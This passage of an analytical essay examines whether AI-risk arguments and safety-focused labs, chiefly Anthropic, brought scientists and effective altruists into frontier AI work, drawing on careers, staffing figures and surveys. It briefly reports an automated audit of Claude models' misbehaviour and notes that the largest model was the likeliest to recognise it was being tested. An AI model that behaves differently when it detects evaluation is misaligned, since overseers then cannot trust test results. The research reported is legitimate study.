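The founders' main reply is that scaling was coming anyway, so it was better for people who worried about safety to lead it. Amodei's recollections make this harder to believe. He told Patel that most people in the field were concentrating on the problem in front of them, and that he could not explain why he had been "obsessed with that particular direction". If hardly anyone else saw the case for scaling, there was less reason to hurry. The reply is more convincing for 2021, because GPT-3 was public and DeepMind had Gopher, so staying out would not have stopped others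 from scaling.

On the fourth step, Hao reports that Amodei wanted to scale as fast as possible but not to release the model immediately. He did not control the release. Anthropic acted more as he had intended. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back for safety research, so OpenAI set off the boom that November. Anthropic might have been first to market with a chatbot if its founders had wanted that.

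The fifth step of Ellen's argument has become stronger since he wrote it. He granted that none of Anthropic's releases up to then was a major advance on the state of the art. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had got the impression from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully push the frontier with a launch. By late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on the company's combined index of benchmarks, against 176.4 for OpenAI's best released model, and an unreleased Claude scored 186.3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the small gap between the released models means little, but Anthropic is plainly no longer trailing.

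Anthropic's founders would answer that leading gives them influence over the pace. In November 2026 Amodei said the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. That is a real setback for a company in a race, but it is much shorter than even the low end of the speed-up that Ellen blames on him.

The other half of their defence is that safety research needs frontier models, and the early work on RLHF supports this. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's plans from inside the company, states the dependence explicitly and lists a failed training run or a missed breakthrough among the dangers to the company's safety work.

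Kaplan has since published evidence from four Claude models that went through similar later training. An automated audit scored their misbehaviour, where lower is better. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, which suggests that stronger base models may be easier to align. 机器之心 notes his caveat that the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

Research of this kind requires frontier models, but the researchers do not necessarily have to build them, because outsiders can audit another developer's model if the developer lets them. The founders' argument therefore holds only if other developers would have refused access or ignored the findings. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the need for frontier models.

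### Whether ideas or compute now drive progress

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the previous few years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number, even if it did nothing to slow its research. If progress came only from buying more chips, a few researchers could bring it forward by persuading someone to buy them, as Amodei did, but could add little after that.

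Sam McCandlish made the same point that day and, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If so, what particular people know still makes a difference. But the claim about training compute covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest and most capable ones may well have used more compute.

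Estimates of how fast algorithms improve depend heavily on the method used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public text. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

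Part of the gap may come from the small size of those models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. This makes it hard to separate the contributions of ideas and compute, because a lab that buys more chips also gets more out of its existing ideas. If Patel and Han are right that data matters most, much of the improvement came from patient work on collecting and filtering text, which does not depend on a rare theoretical insight.

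The largest ideas of the period did not come from Anthropic's founders either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* identifies these as the move from LSTMs to Google's transformer in 2017 and 2018, and the correction of Kaplan's rule in 2022. Following Kaplan's rule wasted compute. By Chinchilla's formula, a model with a better balance of size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute, or about half with the refitted constants. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, that saving equals roughly five to nine months of progress. The physicists may therefore have lost some of the time they gained, for as long as other labs followed their advice.

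The loss they learned to predict also accounts for less of the progress than it used to. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. 机器之心 reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. The difference in scores came largely from reinforcement learning. If large-scale reinforcement learning would have taken until 2024 anyway, bringing GPT-3 forward by a year did not bring today's models forward by a full year.

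Even when progress comes from ideas, labs need compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli puts that share below half after accounting for the extra chips that Anthropic had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive.

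Under the same formula, five average researchers who joined a lab of 60, the size of OpenAI in its early years, would have sped up its progress by about 4.5%. Five who joined a lab of 2,000 would speed it up by about 0.14%. The formula cannot account for someone who persuades a lab to use 10,000 chips to train one model, which in 2019 sped up progress by far more than 4.5%. A newcomer in 2026 would have to find something as neglected as scale was then to have a comparable effect, and several rich companies and their AI agents are looking for it too.

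## Entrants from neuroscience, mathematics, philosophy and effective altruism

Very few people who change field get to decide how a lab uses its supercomputer, as Dario Amodei did in 2019. Most write code, run experiments or give advice. Their effect on the workforce depends on why they moved into AI and what they would have done otherwise. Some of the fullest accounts of both are from people who entered from fields other than physics.

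### Two engineers in 2018

Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler both studied at MIT and left doctorates unfinished before joining OpenAI. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, presented them as examples to follow, but they had come to AI for quite different reasons.

Olsson spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University and found the work solitary and slow. She expected to end up doing data science at a company she didn't care about. Then she asked Greg Brockman, whom she knew slightly, whether OpenAI had any jobs, and he told her it was hiring software engineers. Deep learning was on the rise, and she wanted to join in "for ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". Many of her friends worried about AI's long-term effects, so she also liked the idea of working where people discussed this. After she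 joined OpenAI, she found that very few people were thinking seriously about the long term, which led her to start directing her career towards long-term concerns.

The risk arguments therefore did little to get Olsson into AI, although OpenAI may have done more. She named data science as her alternative, but a programmer with her background would probably have moved into machine learning within a few years anyway. She later moved to Google Brain to study adversarial examples, such as images altered slightly so that a model misidentifies them.

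Ziegler said he came to AI through effective altruism. As an undergraduate he had helped prove that a file system would never lose data, which was unrelated to machine learning. Stanford still admitted him to a doctorate in machine learning, and he planned to do safety research there. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea that he thought would make a big difference, and a genetic test had just given him a health scare, which turned out to be a false alarm.

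A few months later Ziegler prepared for OpenAI's interview. Josh Achiam, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, had listed about 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning. Ziegler and a housemate read one or two of them a day for six weeks and reproduced a handful of the results. Ziegler sometimes coded for 12 hours a day. OpenAI hired him as a research engineer on the safety team. He also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

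The risk arguments clearly brought Ziegler into AI. Without OpenAI, he would probably have gone to MIRI or back to Stanford, so joining the lab moved him into the frontier workforce from other safety work. His job was in safety, but it also helped advance capabilities. His team collected human feedback to teach AI systems to use language, an early form of the RLHF that later made chatbots so useful.

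### From malaria nets to machine learning

Effective altruists usually compare problems by asking how much is at stake, how many people already work on them and how much difference extra effort would make. Suppose bed nets save one life for every $5,000, so $10 million saves 2,000 people. Now suppose $10 million of AI safety research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, and the benefit is far larger for anyone who also counts future generations.

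The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is one in ten million, the research is worth 800 present lives, fewer than the nets would save. People who distrust such guesses can stay with malaria work, while people who give great weight to future generations may choose AI even if the chance is much smaller.

Climate change also threatens future generations, but governments, companies and thousands of scientists already work on it. Very few people worked on AI risk in the mid-2010s, so one more person seemed likely to make a bigger difference there. People who cared about farm animals needed a further reason to switch, since human extinction would mainly affect humans. But they were used to comparing very different kinds of harm, and advanced AI could affect animals too.

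Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that partly funded Jared Kaplan's theory papers, made this comparison part of its work. It paid for malaria prevention and campaigns against keeping hens in cages, and around 2019 it set up a team to examine the case for worrying about AI. One summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted readers who distrusted the staff to be able to check the argument. It therefore wanted its reports to resemble those of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes detailed estimates of what bed nets achieve.

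Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, where he turned much of the team's research into a popular series of essays. According to 80,000 Hours, he took leave in March 2023 to explore working directly on AI safety. He later joined Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he had close ties to the company regardless of his view of its strategy. He still draws on his earlier causes in his work, and in 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* he discusses what people who want to regulate AI can learn from successful campaigns for farm animals.

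For readers who accepted the ranking and needed a job in the field, 80,000 Hours published a reading list on AI safety in 2016, a review of machine-learning doctorates in 2017, and an interview with the researcher Jan Leike on how to become an alignment researcher in March 2018. In November 2018 it added Olsson's step-by-step guide to becoming a machine-learning engineer without a doctorate.

The advice was to start at once. Olsson suggested taking the smallest step towards machine learning. A programmer might take a statistics course, do some data science in their current job, or do ordinary software work at an organisation that used machine learning. Ziegler favoured reproducing papers straight away and learning any missing mathematics along the way. People without savings could apply to Effective Altruism Grants, which might cover their living costs while they retrained.

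Jobs were available for some of them. OpenAI's safety team had six people and had just advertised for a software engineer, who needed no machine learning experience, for tasks such as building a website to collect human feedback and making experiments run faster. When a small team has money and unfilled posts, each recruit probably adds nearly one person to the workforce.

By making entry easier, the guides probably brought in more people but also made each of them easier to replace. If a good programmer can qualify in six weeks, a lab that loses one candidate can soon find another, whereas a job that needs six years of training may stay unfilled. Ziegler, though, had trained at MIT and been accepted by Stanford, and someone with a weaker record might have read the same 50 papers without qualifying.

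### Joining a lab in spite of doubts about it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led its team on AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. By then he had worked on AI risk for almost seven years, so his move added to a frontier lab's staff but not to the number of people working on the problem.

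In the essay he published about his decision to take the job, he estimated a chance of 10% or more that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might do so first.

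He nevertheless thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even though it contributes to the race. His reasons were that a frontier company can study alignment on the most capable models and share the results, reveal dangerous behaviour, set standards for its rivals and argue for regulation with unusual credibility. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

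Carlsmith recognised that this thought experiment depends on displacement, and warned in a footnote that anyone who tries it has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also conceded that one argument for thinking the company does net harm is that it has absorbed so much safety talent.

He also argued that the company's overall effect does not settle whether he should work there. He expects a recruit, by default, to strengthen whatever an employer is already doing. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and he thinks safety researchers such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez are right to be at Anthropic. This argument applies better to someone who writes a model's principles than to someone who speeds up its training, though giving the model a dependable character also helps to sell it.

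One objection to the job was that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much. Carlsmith gave this some weight but still thought the work worth trying. Another objection was that people who want to restrain AI development should work from outside the companies, which have reason to resist restraint. He replied that a pause is mainly useful for buying time to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that work too, and that people inside a lab can also promote restraint.

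He had less to say against the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI. He thought his job there was a better opportunity than he would have had elsewhere, but otherwise he accepted the drawback.

The shares Carlsmith would receive posed an even harder problem. A reader argued that someone who helps judge Claude should not stand to lose a fortune if he concludes that training it further is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but planned to accept the shares for now, because he wanted to be able to donate, to have security and freedom, and to help his family. He promised to keep reconsidering and hoped he would leave if he came to think the move was a mistake.

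If he had not joined Anthropic, he would probably have done more research and writing about AI risk outside the labs. Hiring him therefore added to Anthropic's staff without depriving a rival of someone who would have made its models more capable.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. Minutes later he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, as Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*.

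In 2025 Jacob Tsimerman co-wrote a paper on ways that AI could lead to the deaths of all or most people. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and a lab the best place for him to work on it. He thinks mathematicians could help prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways.

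AI was also making mathematics less attractive to him. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at their work within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because the careers they were training for might not exist. He loves being the first to solve hard problems, and he was not sure the work would mean enough to him if machines always solved them first. The podcast TOE describes him as grieving even as he left academia temporarily for OpenAI.

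So AI's progress gave Tsimerman a reason to leave mathematics, and he chose what to do next because of its dangers. That makes it hard to use his case to estimate what share of such moves concern about risk caused, because other mathematicians may leave for AI companies without caring about risk at all. Pay seems unlikely to explain his choice. As a graduate student he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part-time for another investment firm, then returned to mathematics because he found the research freer. However, he was on leave from Toronto, so he could try OpenAI without giving up his professorship.

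Less than two months after the medal, Tsimerman announced a second venture. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, an independent organisation near San Francisco that he co-founded and where he will be scientific director. It plans its first full research semester for January 2027. Hemmadi reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026) that it will bring together up to 30 mathematics professors to learn from and work with people who develop the most advanced models. Neither article reports whether Tsimerman will stay at OpenAI, so his time in the frontier workforce may be short.

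Other scientists have started safety work without joining a lab. In late 2025, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a six-week programme, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, for mathematicians who wanted to contribute. Researchers from cryptography and other fields have founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) to look for designs whose safety people can analyse before deployment. Because a worried mathematician in 2026 can choose between several kinds of safety work, a decision to join a lab is stronger evidence of the lab's appeal than it would have been in 2018.

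Academics who join labs on leave also complicate any headcount. Tiku reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who went to Anthropic, and Alexander Imas, who went to Google, are all on leave from their universities. They study AI's effects on jobs, so they fall outside the technical workforce. But technical academics also join labs on leave, and Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who do so to stay in industry. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, reports that Gonzalez thinks it is very hard to return to a university's equipment after using a lab's.

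### People who came for other reasons

Yao Shunyu, the physicist who left Berkeley for Anthropic in 2024, is the best contrast, because he chose a safety-branded lab and never mentions safety. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, he writes that he thought physics offered young people too few chances. Theoretical physics had been short of new experiments for many years, which made it hard to judge whether a theory mattered or to settle a disagreement.

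AI reminded Yao of the study of heat in the seventeenth century. Nobody then knew what heat was, but Robert Boyle could still establish how a gas's pressure depends on its volume, and such laws eventually guided engine builders. Yao saw scaling laws as a modern equivalent. His first research was used in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he enjoyed seeing it immediately improve a frontier model.

Yao still calls Anthropic one of the best places for physicists, and perhaps for other scientists with doctorates, to start in AI. If he is right, Anthropic may have helped him enter the field even though the risk arguments did not move him, because a rival might have wanted more experience. A year later he had that experience and Google DeepMind hired him, so a lab that presents itself as focused on safety had in effect trained a capabilities researcher for a competitor. He attributed about 40% of his decision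 to leave to Anthropic's hostile statements about China, and said that most of his other reasons involved confidential information.

The mathematician Ken Ono left the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a start-up whose AI tools check proofs. He told Physics Today that he earns a similar salary there, though he also has shares in the company, which investors valued at $1.6 billion. He wants to help researchers use AI to think more creatively and across more disciplines. Axiom is not a frontier lab, but his move is evidence that senior mathematicians will enter AI without a safety motive or a big raise.

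Some entrants have given no public reason. 张 reports that Maissam Barkeshli, a theoretical physicist, joined Anthropic in July 2026, but does not say why. The article says professors more widely are leaving because the labs have an enormous supply of compute. Barkeshli could have moved for that reason or out of fear of AI, and his choice of employer does not show his motive.

Fear and curiosity can also motivate the same person, especially in interpretability, which, like neuroscience, studies the activity inside a network. Jack Lindsey, a neuroscientist, and Joshua Batson, who came from biology, do this work at Anthropic. In an interview with Astera, a science foundation, a researcher who had turned to understanding AI called its implications for society scary, but also welcomed the chance to learn more about human thought. Asking such a person to choose one motive would not be very informative.

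### First jobs and likely alternatives

The last column is a judgement, except where the person named an alternative.

| | Came from | First role at an AI company | Reason given | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson | Neuroscience | Software engineering, OpenAI | Faster, less solitary work; pay and prestige; friends' concerns | Data science, perhaps then machine learning |
| Ziegler | Formal verification | Safety, OpenAI | AI's likely impact on the world | MIRI or a doctorate in AI safety |
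| Karnofsky | Grant-making | Safety, Anthropic | To work directly on AI safety | A grant-maker or safety nonprofit |
| Carlsmith | Philosophy | Safety, Anthropic | To help the arrival of advanced AI go well | Research on AI risk outside the labs |
| Tsimerman | Mathematics | Safety, OpenAI | The importance of AI safety | Safety research at a university or nonprofit |
| Yao | Physics | Capabilities, Anthropic | More chances for young people | Another AI lab or quantum computing |
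| Ono | Mathematics | Mathematical AI, Axiom | To help researchers think creatively | His professorship |
| Barkeshli | Physics | Not reported | None | Unknown |

The four people who gave AI's dangers or importance as their main reason all took safety jobs, and their most likely alternatives were safety jobs elsewhere. The risk arguments had persuaded them before a lab offered them a job, and the labs then brought them into the frontier workforce. Olsson and Yao, who had more ordinary reasons, did more general or capabilities work and might well have ended up in AI anyway.

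If most field switchers resemble these people, the risk arguments enlarged the labs' safety teams much more than their capabilities teams. But a person's first job doesn't reliably predict their later work. Tom Brown, for example, joined OpenAI hoping to help with safety but ended up helping write the fast code used in the scaling-law experiments.

These cases also share a backer, Open Philanthropy. It employed Karnofsky and Carlsmith and was the largest supporter of 80,000 Hours, which advised would-be engineers to follow Ziegler's example. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has provided the first $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. A few decisions at one grant-maker may therefore explain much of what looks like many people independently reaching the same conclusion.

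### Who writes about changing career

80,000 Hours had a direct interest in finding people who had switched fields successfully. Wiblin opened the 2018 episode by asking listeners to report how the organisation had changed their careers, because its donors needed to know. Olsson and Ziegler were sensible guests for a show about getting into AI, but it would also have been useful to hear from someone who spent the same six weeks on the same papers and failed the interview.

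The date of the interview also matters. By 2018 Olsson was thinking about AI's long-term effects and writing a guide for people who wanted to work on safety. A survey of only her current motives would have counted her among the people who entered the field because of the risk arguments, although she became serious about those arguments after she entered.

Carlsmith writes about difficult decisions for a living, and he wanted to make sure nobody took his new job as an endorsement of everything Anthropic does. An engineer who joins for the salary doesn't have that worry and has little reason to publish an essay about joining. Yao planned to write one when he joined Anthropic, but he was too busy with work there and finished it only in the week between resigning and starting at Google DeepMind.

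## What the labs' staffing figures show

Staffing figures include people whom nobody interviews. Anthropic reports on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff had no prior experience of machine learning and about half have doctorates.

The half of the technical staff with doctorates and the half with no previous experience of machine learning may be mostly different people, so these figures don't show that half the staff are scientists who changed field. If nearly all the doctorates are in machine learning, hardly anyone belongs to both groups. If nearly all are in other subjects, the overlap could approach half the staff. If having a doctorate were unrelated to having experience in the field, the overlap would be a quarter. The true share is probably lower than that, because a company that trains neural networks surely employs many people who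 wrote their theses on them.

Most of the other newcomers are presumably software engineers. An engineer who leaves a payments company for Anthropic has entered AI from outside, but her new work is closer to her old work than a cosmologist's would be, and any rival might have hired her. The figure also leaves out some people who changed field. Jared Kaplan would presumably count as experienced, because he had left physics before he co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic does not define "prior ML experience", which could mean a job, a degree or an online course.

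Anthropic's interpretability team has also said that most of its members came from other fields. Few people specialised in interpretability before the late 2010s, so a team that wanted experienced scientists had to recruit from other fields. Interpretability is mostly safety work, so the team's make-up is weak evidence about who trains the largest models.

### From 35 people to 5,300

Anthropic has grown so fast that one year's staffing figure may not describe the company a year later. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* gives 85 staff at the start of 2023 and 300 towards the end. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The 5,300 figure comes from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*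 (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

| Date | Anthropic's staff | Largest share of the September 2026 staff they could make up |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | About 35 | 0.7% |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 1.6% |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 6% |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | 18% |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 | 100% |

At least 82% of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 had therefore joined since the end of 2024, and more than 98% since the start of 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out. By then, a physicist could learn that AI might be a good career without reading Bostrom on AI risk.

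In August 2023, Dario Amodei told Patel that there "might be 30 or 40" physicists at Anthropic. If the company grew steadily that year, it had about 200 staff at the time, which would make physicists 15% to 20% of the total and a larger share of the technical staff. The share of all staff could be as low as 10% if Anthropic had already reached 300 people, or as high as 47% if it still had only 85.

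It is uncertain whether that share held as Anthropic grew. If physicists still made up 15% to 20% of the staff in September 2026, the company would have employed roughly 800 to 1,060 of them. If they made up only 3% of everyone it hired after Amodei spoke, the number would be below 200. The lower estimate seems more likely for the company as a whole, since a business with billions in revenue needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and the founders knew a limited number of physicists.

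OpenAI grew quickly too, from 375 people in February 2023 to 770 late that year, by The Information's count. More than 400 former Apple employees now work there, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). That is more than half of OpenAI's total staff in late 2023, so the company must be far larger now. Google DeepMind's staff are harder to count because its parent company, Alphabet, reports employees for the whole group.

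### The case for hiring people who don't know the field

Amodei told Anjney Midha that hiring outsiders makes sense because ability matters more than long experience in a young, fast-changing field. He told Patel that machine learning did not yet have "an enormous amount of depth" and that people with physics doctorates could contribute very quickly "in most cases".

This could be true in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Suppose a researcher gains one unit of useful knowledge a year, and half of what anyone knows goes out of date every two years. A newcomer with two years' experience then has about half as much useful knowledge as someone with ten. If knowledge instead takes 20 years to lose half its value, the newcomer has less than a quarter as much. A very able newcomer might make up the difference in the first case, but would struggle in the second. These rates are invented,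 but machine learning looked like the first case when the transformer displaced the LSTM and much of what researchers knew about LSTMs stopped being useful.

Anthropic's advice to applicants fits the theory. The company tells them to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CVs, and says many of its staff never went to college. It also advises engineers to apply as engineers, because they do better in those interviews and can still do research if hired. All of Anthropic's papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author. But candidates for technical jobs have to write code during the interview, so a theorist who has never programmed would need to prepare.

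Anthropic has not published the statistics that Amodei mentioned to Midha, and they would need careful interpretation. If Anthropic's physicists get better performance ratings than colleagues with machine learning degrees, that may be because interviewers hired people with no record in the field only when they were exceptional. The physicists would then do better on average even if training in physics gave them no advantage. A fairer test would compare people who did equally well in the same interviews, including those who later left.

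The number of physicists may also reflect the founders' contacts. In the same answer to Patel, Amodei said that he, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish knew a lot of other physicists and so were able to hire them. A lab with three chemists among its founders might have hired 30 or 40 chemists and attributed that to how fast chemists learn.

If the generalist theory is right, Anthropic could hire people a more conventional employer would have turned away, which makes it more likely that some of them enlarged the frontier workforce. But as with the career guides for engineers, easier entry also makes each recruit easier to replace.

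### What Patel asked and what Amodei answered

Patel then asked Amodei whether he was concerned that he was bringing more people into the AI ecosystem. Patel suggested that many people who would have gone into physics or finance had gone into AI because Anthropic existed and recruited them. He said Amodei obviously cared about safety, but these people might one day leave and get funding to start something of their own.

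Amodei treated this as one of many side effects of building frontier models. He said Anthropic was also "causing GPUs to exist", because its demand for AI chips leads manufacturers to make more. Anyone who accepts that they need to build frontier models will cause such effects, and can't currently control many of them.

He then argued that a lot of these people would have moved anyway. Physicists went into finance 20 years earlier because it was a hot field, he said, and now machine learning was hot. In his view, Anthropic had not caused these people to move "when they had no interest previously". But he conceded that "at the margin, you're bidding things up" and that some of the movement would not have happened otherwise. He called it all "part of the calculus". He did not address the part of the question about people leaving to start something of their own.

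Amodei's concession deserves some weight because he could have given a more comfortable answer. His point about prior interest is weaker, since a physicist can be interested in machine learning for years and still join a hedge fund because it offers her a job. To know whether Anthropic made a difference, we would need to know whether another AI company would have hired her.

The remark about bidding things up is more useful because it describes an increase in demand for researchers. Suppose Anthropic used money new to the field to create 35 posts, about Amodei's guess at the number of physicists. With the elasticities used earlier for founders, about nine to 30 of those posts would be net additions. Physicists choosing between finance and AI probably respond strongly to pay, which suggests a figure nearer 30.

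### Physicists at labs without a safety appeal

Physicists who joined AI companies that did not appeal to safety provide one test of Amodei's answer. He is a good example himself, because Baidu hired him in 2014 although he had no record in machine learning.

Google also hired people trained in theoretical physics, including Yasaman Bahri and Ethan Dyer, who worked with Kaplan on explaining scaling laws. Misha Laskin, who moved into AI because of AlphaGo, later worked at Google DeepMind.

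OpenAI for Science, a team set up in 2025 to build AI tools for researchers, recruited Alex Lupsasca, a black hole physicist. The team attracts scientists mainly with the prospect of speeding up their research. Lupsasca is a less exact comparison, because someone who joins a lab to do physics with AI wants something different from someone who joins to train models.

These cases support Amodei's claim that much of the movement would have happened anyway, since AI companies wanted physicists and physicists wanted to join them even without any talk of danger. But the cases can't show how much, because that depends on hiring rates. The ideal test would compare the share of physicists among Anthropic's hires with the share among Google's, for the same year and the same kind of work, but labs do not publish figures in that form.

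Suppose, for illustration, that such a comparison found physicists were 5% of a similar group at Google in 2023. At that rate, Anthropic's 200 or so staff would have included ten physicists, leaving another 20 or 30 to explain. The safety mission might account for some of them, and the founders' friendships and faith in generalists for the others. Several could have been working at Google if Anthropic had not existed.

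The date of each hire also matters. A physicist who joined Google in 2024 is poor evidence of what would have happened without safety-branded labs, because she joined during a boom set off by ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which released it, began as one of those labs. Hiring at Baidu in 2014 and at Google before GPT-3 is better evidence, although AI companies were hiring far fewer people then.

Some distinguished scientists who join a lab already worked in AI. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work at DeepMind, left Google for Anthropic in July 2026, Axios reported.

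### Money and the mission

Axios was the first to report, in August 2026, that Amodei had expressed concern about new talent coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. The report was a single sentence citing one unnamed source. Axios gave no numbers and did not report that most recruits came for the money.

Later that month, in *Scoop* (2026), Axios described how Anthropic questions job candidates about this. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggestions rather than a fixed script. Two former employees said the question was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind,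 an anonymous workplace site, indicate that candidates were being asked it in 2025.

Answers to such a question are weak evidence of motive. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Later candidates can read that post and prepare a better one. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews.

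The financial attraction is large. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees' holdings averaged roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Early hires hold much more than that, so a typical recent recruit presumably has far less.

People can both want the money and care about the mission. Anthropic offers to match employees' equity donations one for one, up to 25% of their grant, so an effective altruist might join partly to give the proceeds away. Someone who would be unhappy to lose a fortune may still have entered AI years earlier because of its risks.

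Recruits who come mainly for the money are less likely to have needed a safety-branded lab to bring them into AI, because OpenAI and Google can pay them too. The exception is someone no rival would have hired. If a physicist left a trading firm because Anthropic was willing to train outsiders, she counts toward the share of recruits whom safety-branded labs brought into AI, even if she came for the equity and has never worried about AI.

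## Surveys of what moved people to change career

Someone interviewing for a job at Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate how much its mission matters to them. In surveys with no job at stake, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023 what had shaped their careers. Most of them worked or might work on catastrophic risks. In 2023, 60% named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's own team was funding.

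The surveys can't show that 60% of these people would otherwise have stayed out of AI, given who the funder chose and what it asked them.

### Whom the funder asked

The 2020 survey is the better documented of the two. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied. It offered each a $200 fee, which they could give to charity, for a questionnaire it expected to take two hours but which probably took about three.

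The survey was by invitation only. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. As a rough test, the funder asked advisers to consider whether they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation if that were the only way to keep the person in the field. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

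About 90% of the chosen people replied, but that does not make them typical. The advisers could recommend only people they had heard of, and they presumably heard of many through effective altruist organisations, conferences and university groups. They were unlikely to hear of a physicist who read Bostrom on their own and took a job at Google. Because this social network helped to select the respondents, they were also likely to mention it in their answers.

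Not all the respondents worked on AI. The funder was interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to benefit people far in the future and includes preventing pandemics and recruiting for effective altruism. Open Philanthropy counted 39% who had a doctorate or were working on one, and 68% who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Those subjects include computer science, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how many people came to AI from other fields.

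The 2023 survey was similar but larger, with 329 respondents. A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving who signs as Asya described it in an essay urging more people to do capacity-building, which means bringing others into work on AI risk through programmes, events, writing and grants. Respondents included employees of AI labs, staff of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The 60% figure covers all respondents, not just those at frontier labs.

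Many respondents may never have switched field. Those in the 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, before most people have started a career. Asya describes Marius, who received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then machine learning to prepare for safety work, and later founded Apollo, an AI safety organisation. The arguments about AI risk may well have brought him into the field, but a count of physicists and philosophers who changed career would not include him.

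### What people named

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people to list anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, comparing themselves with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or school friends. Respondents then picked the four most important factors. The question did not mention entering AI, and someone who had been in machine learning for years could answer by naming whatever persuaded them to work on safety.

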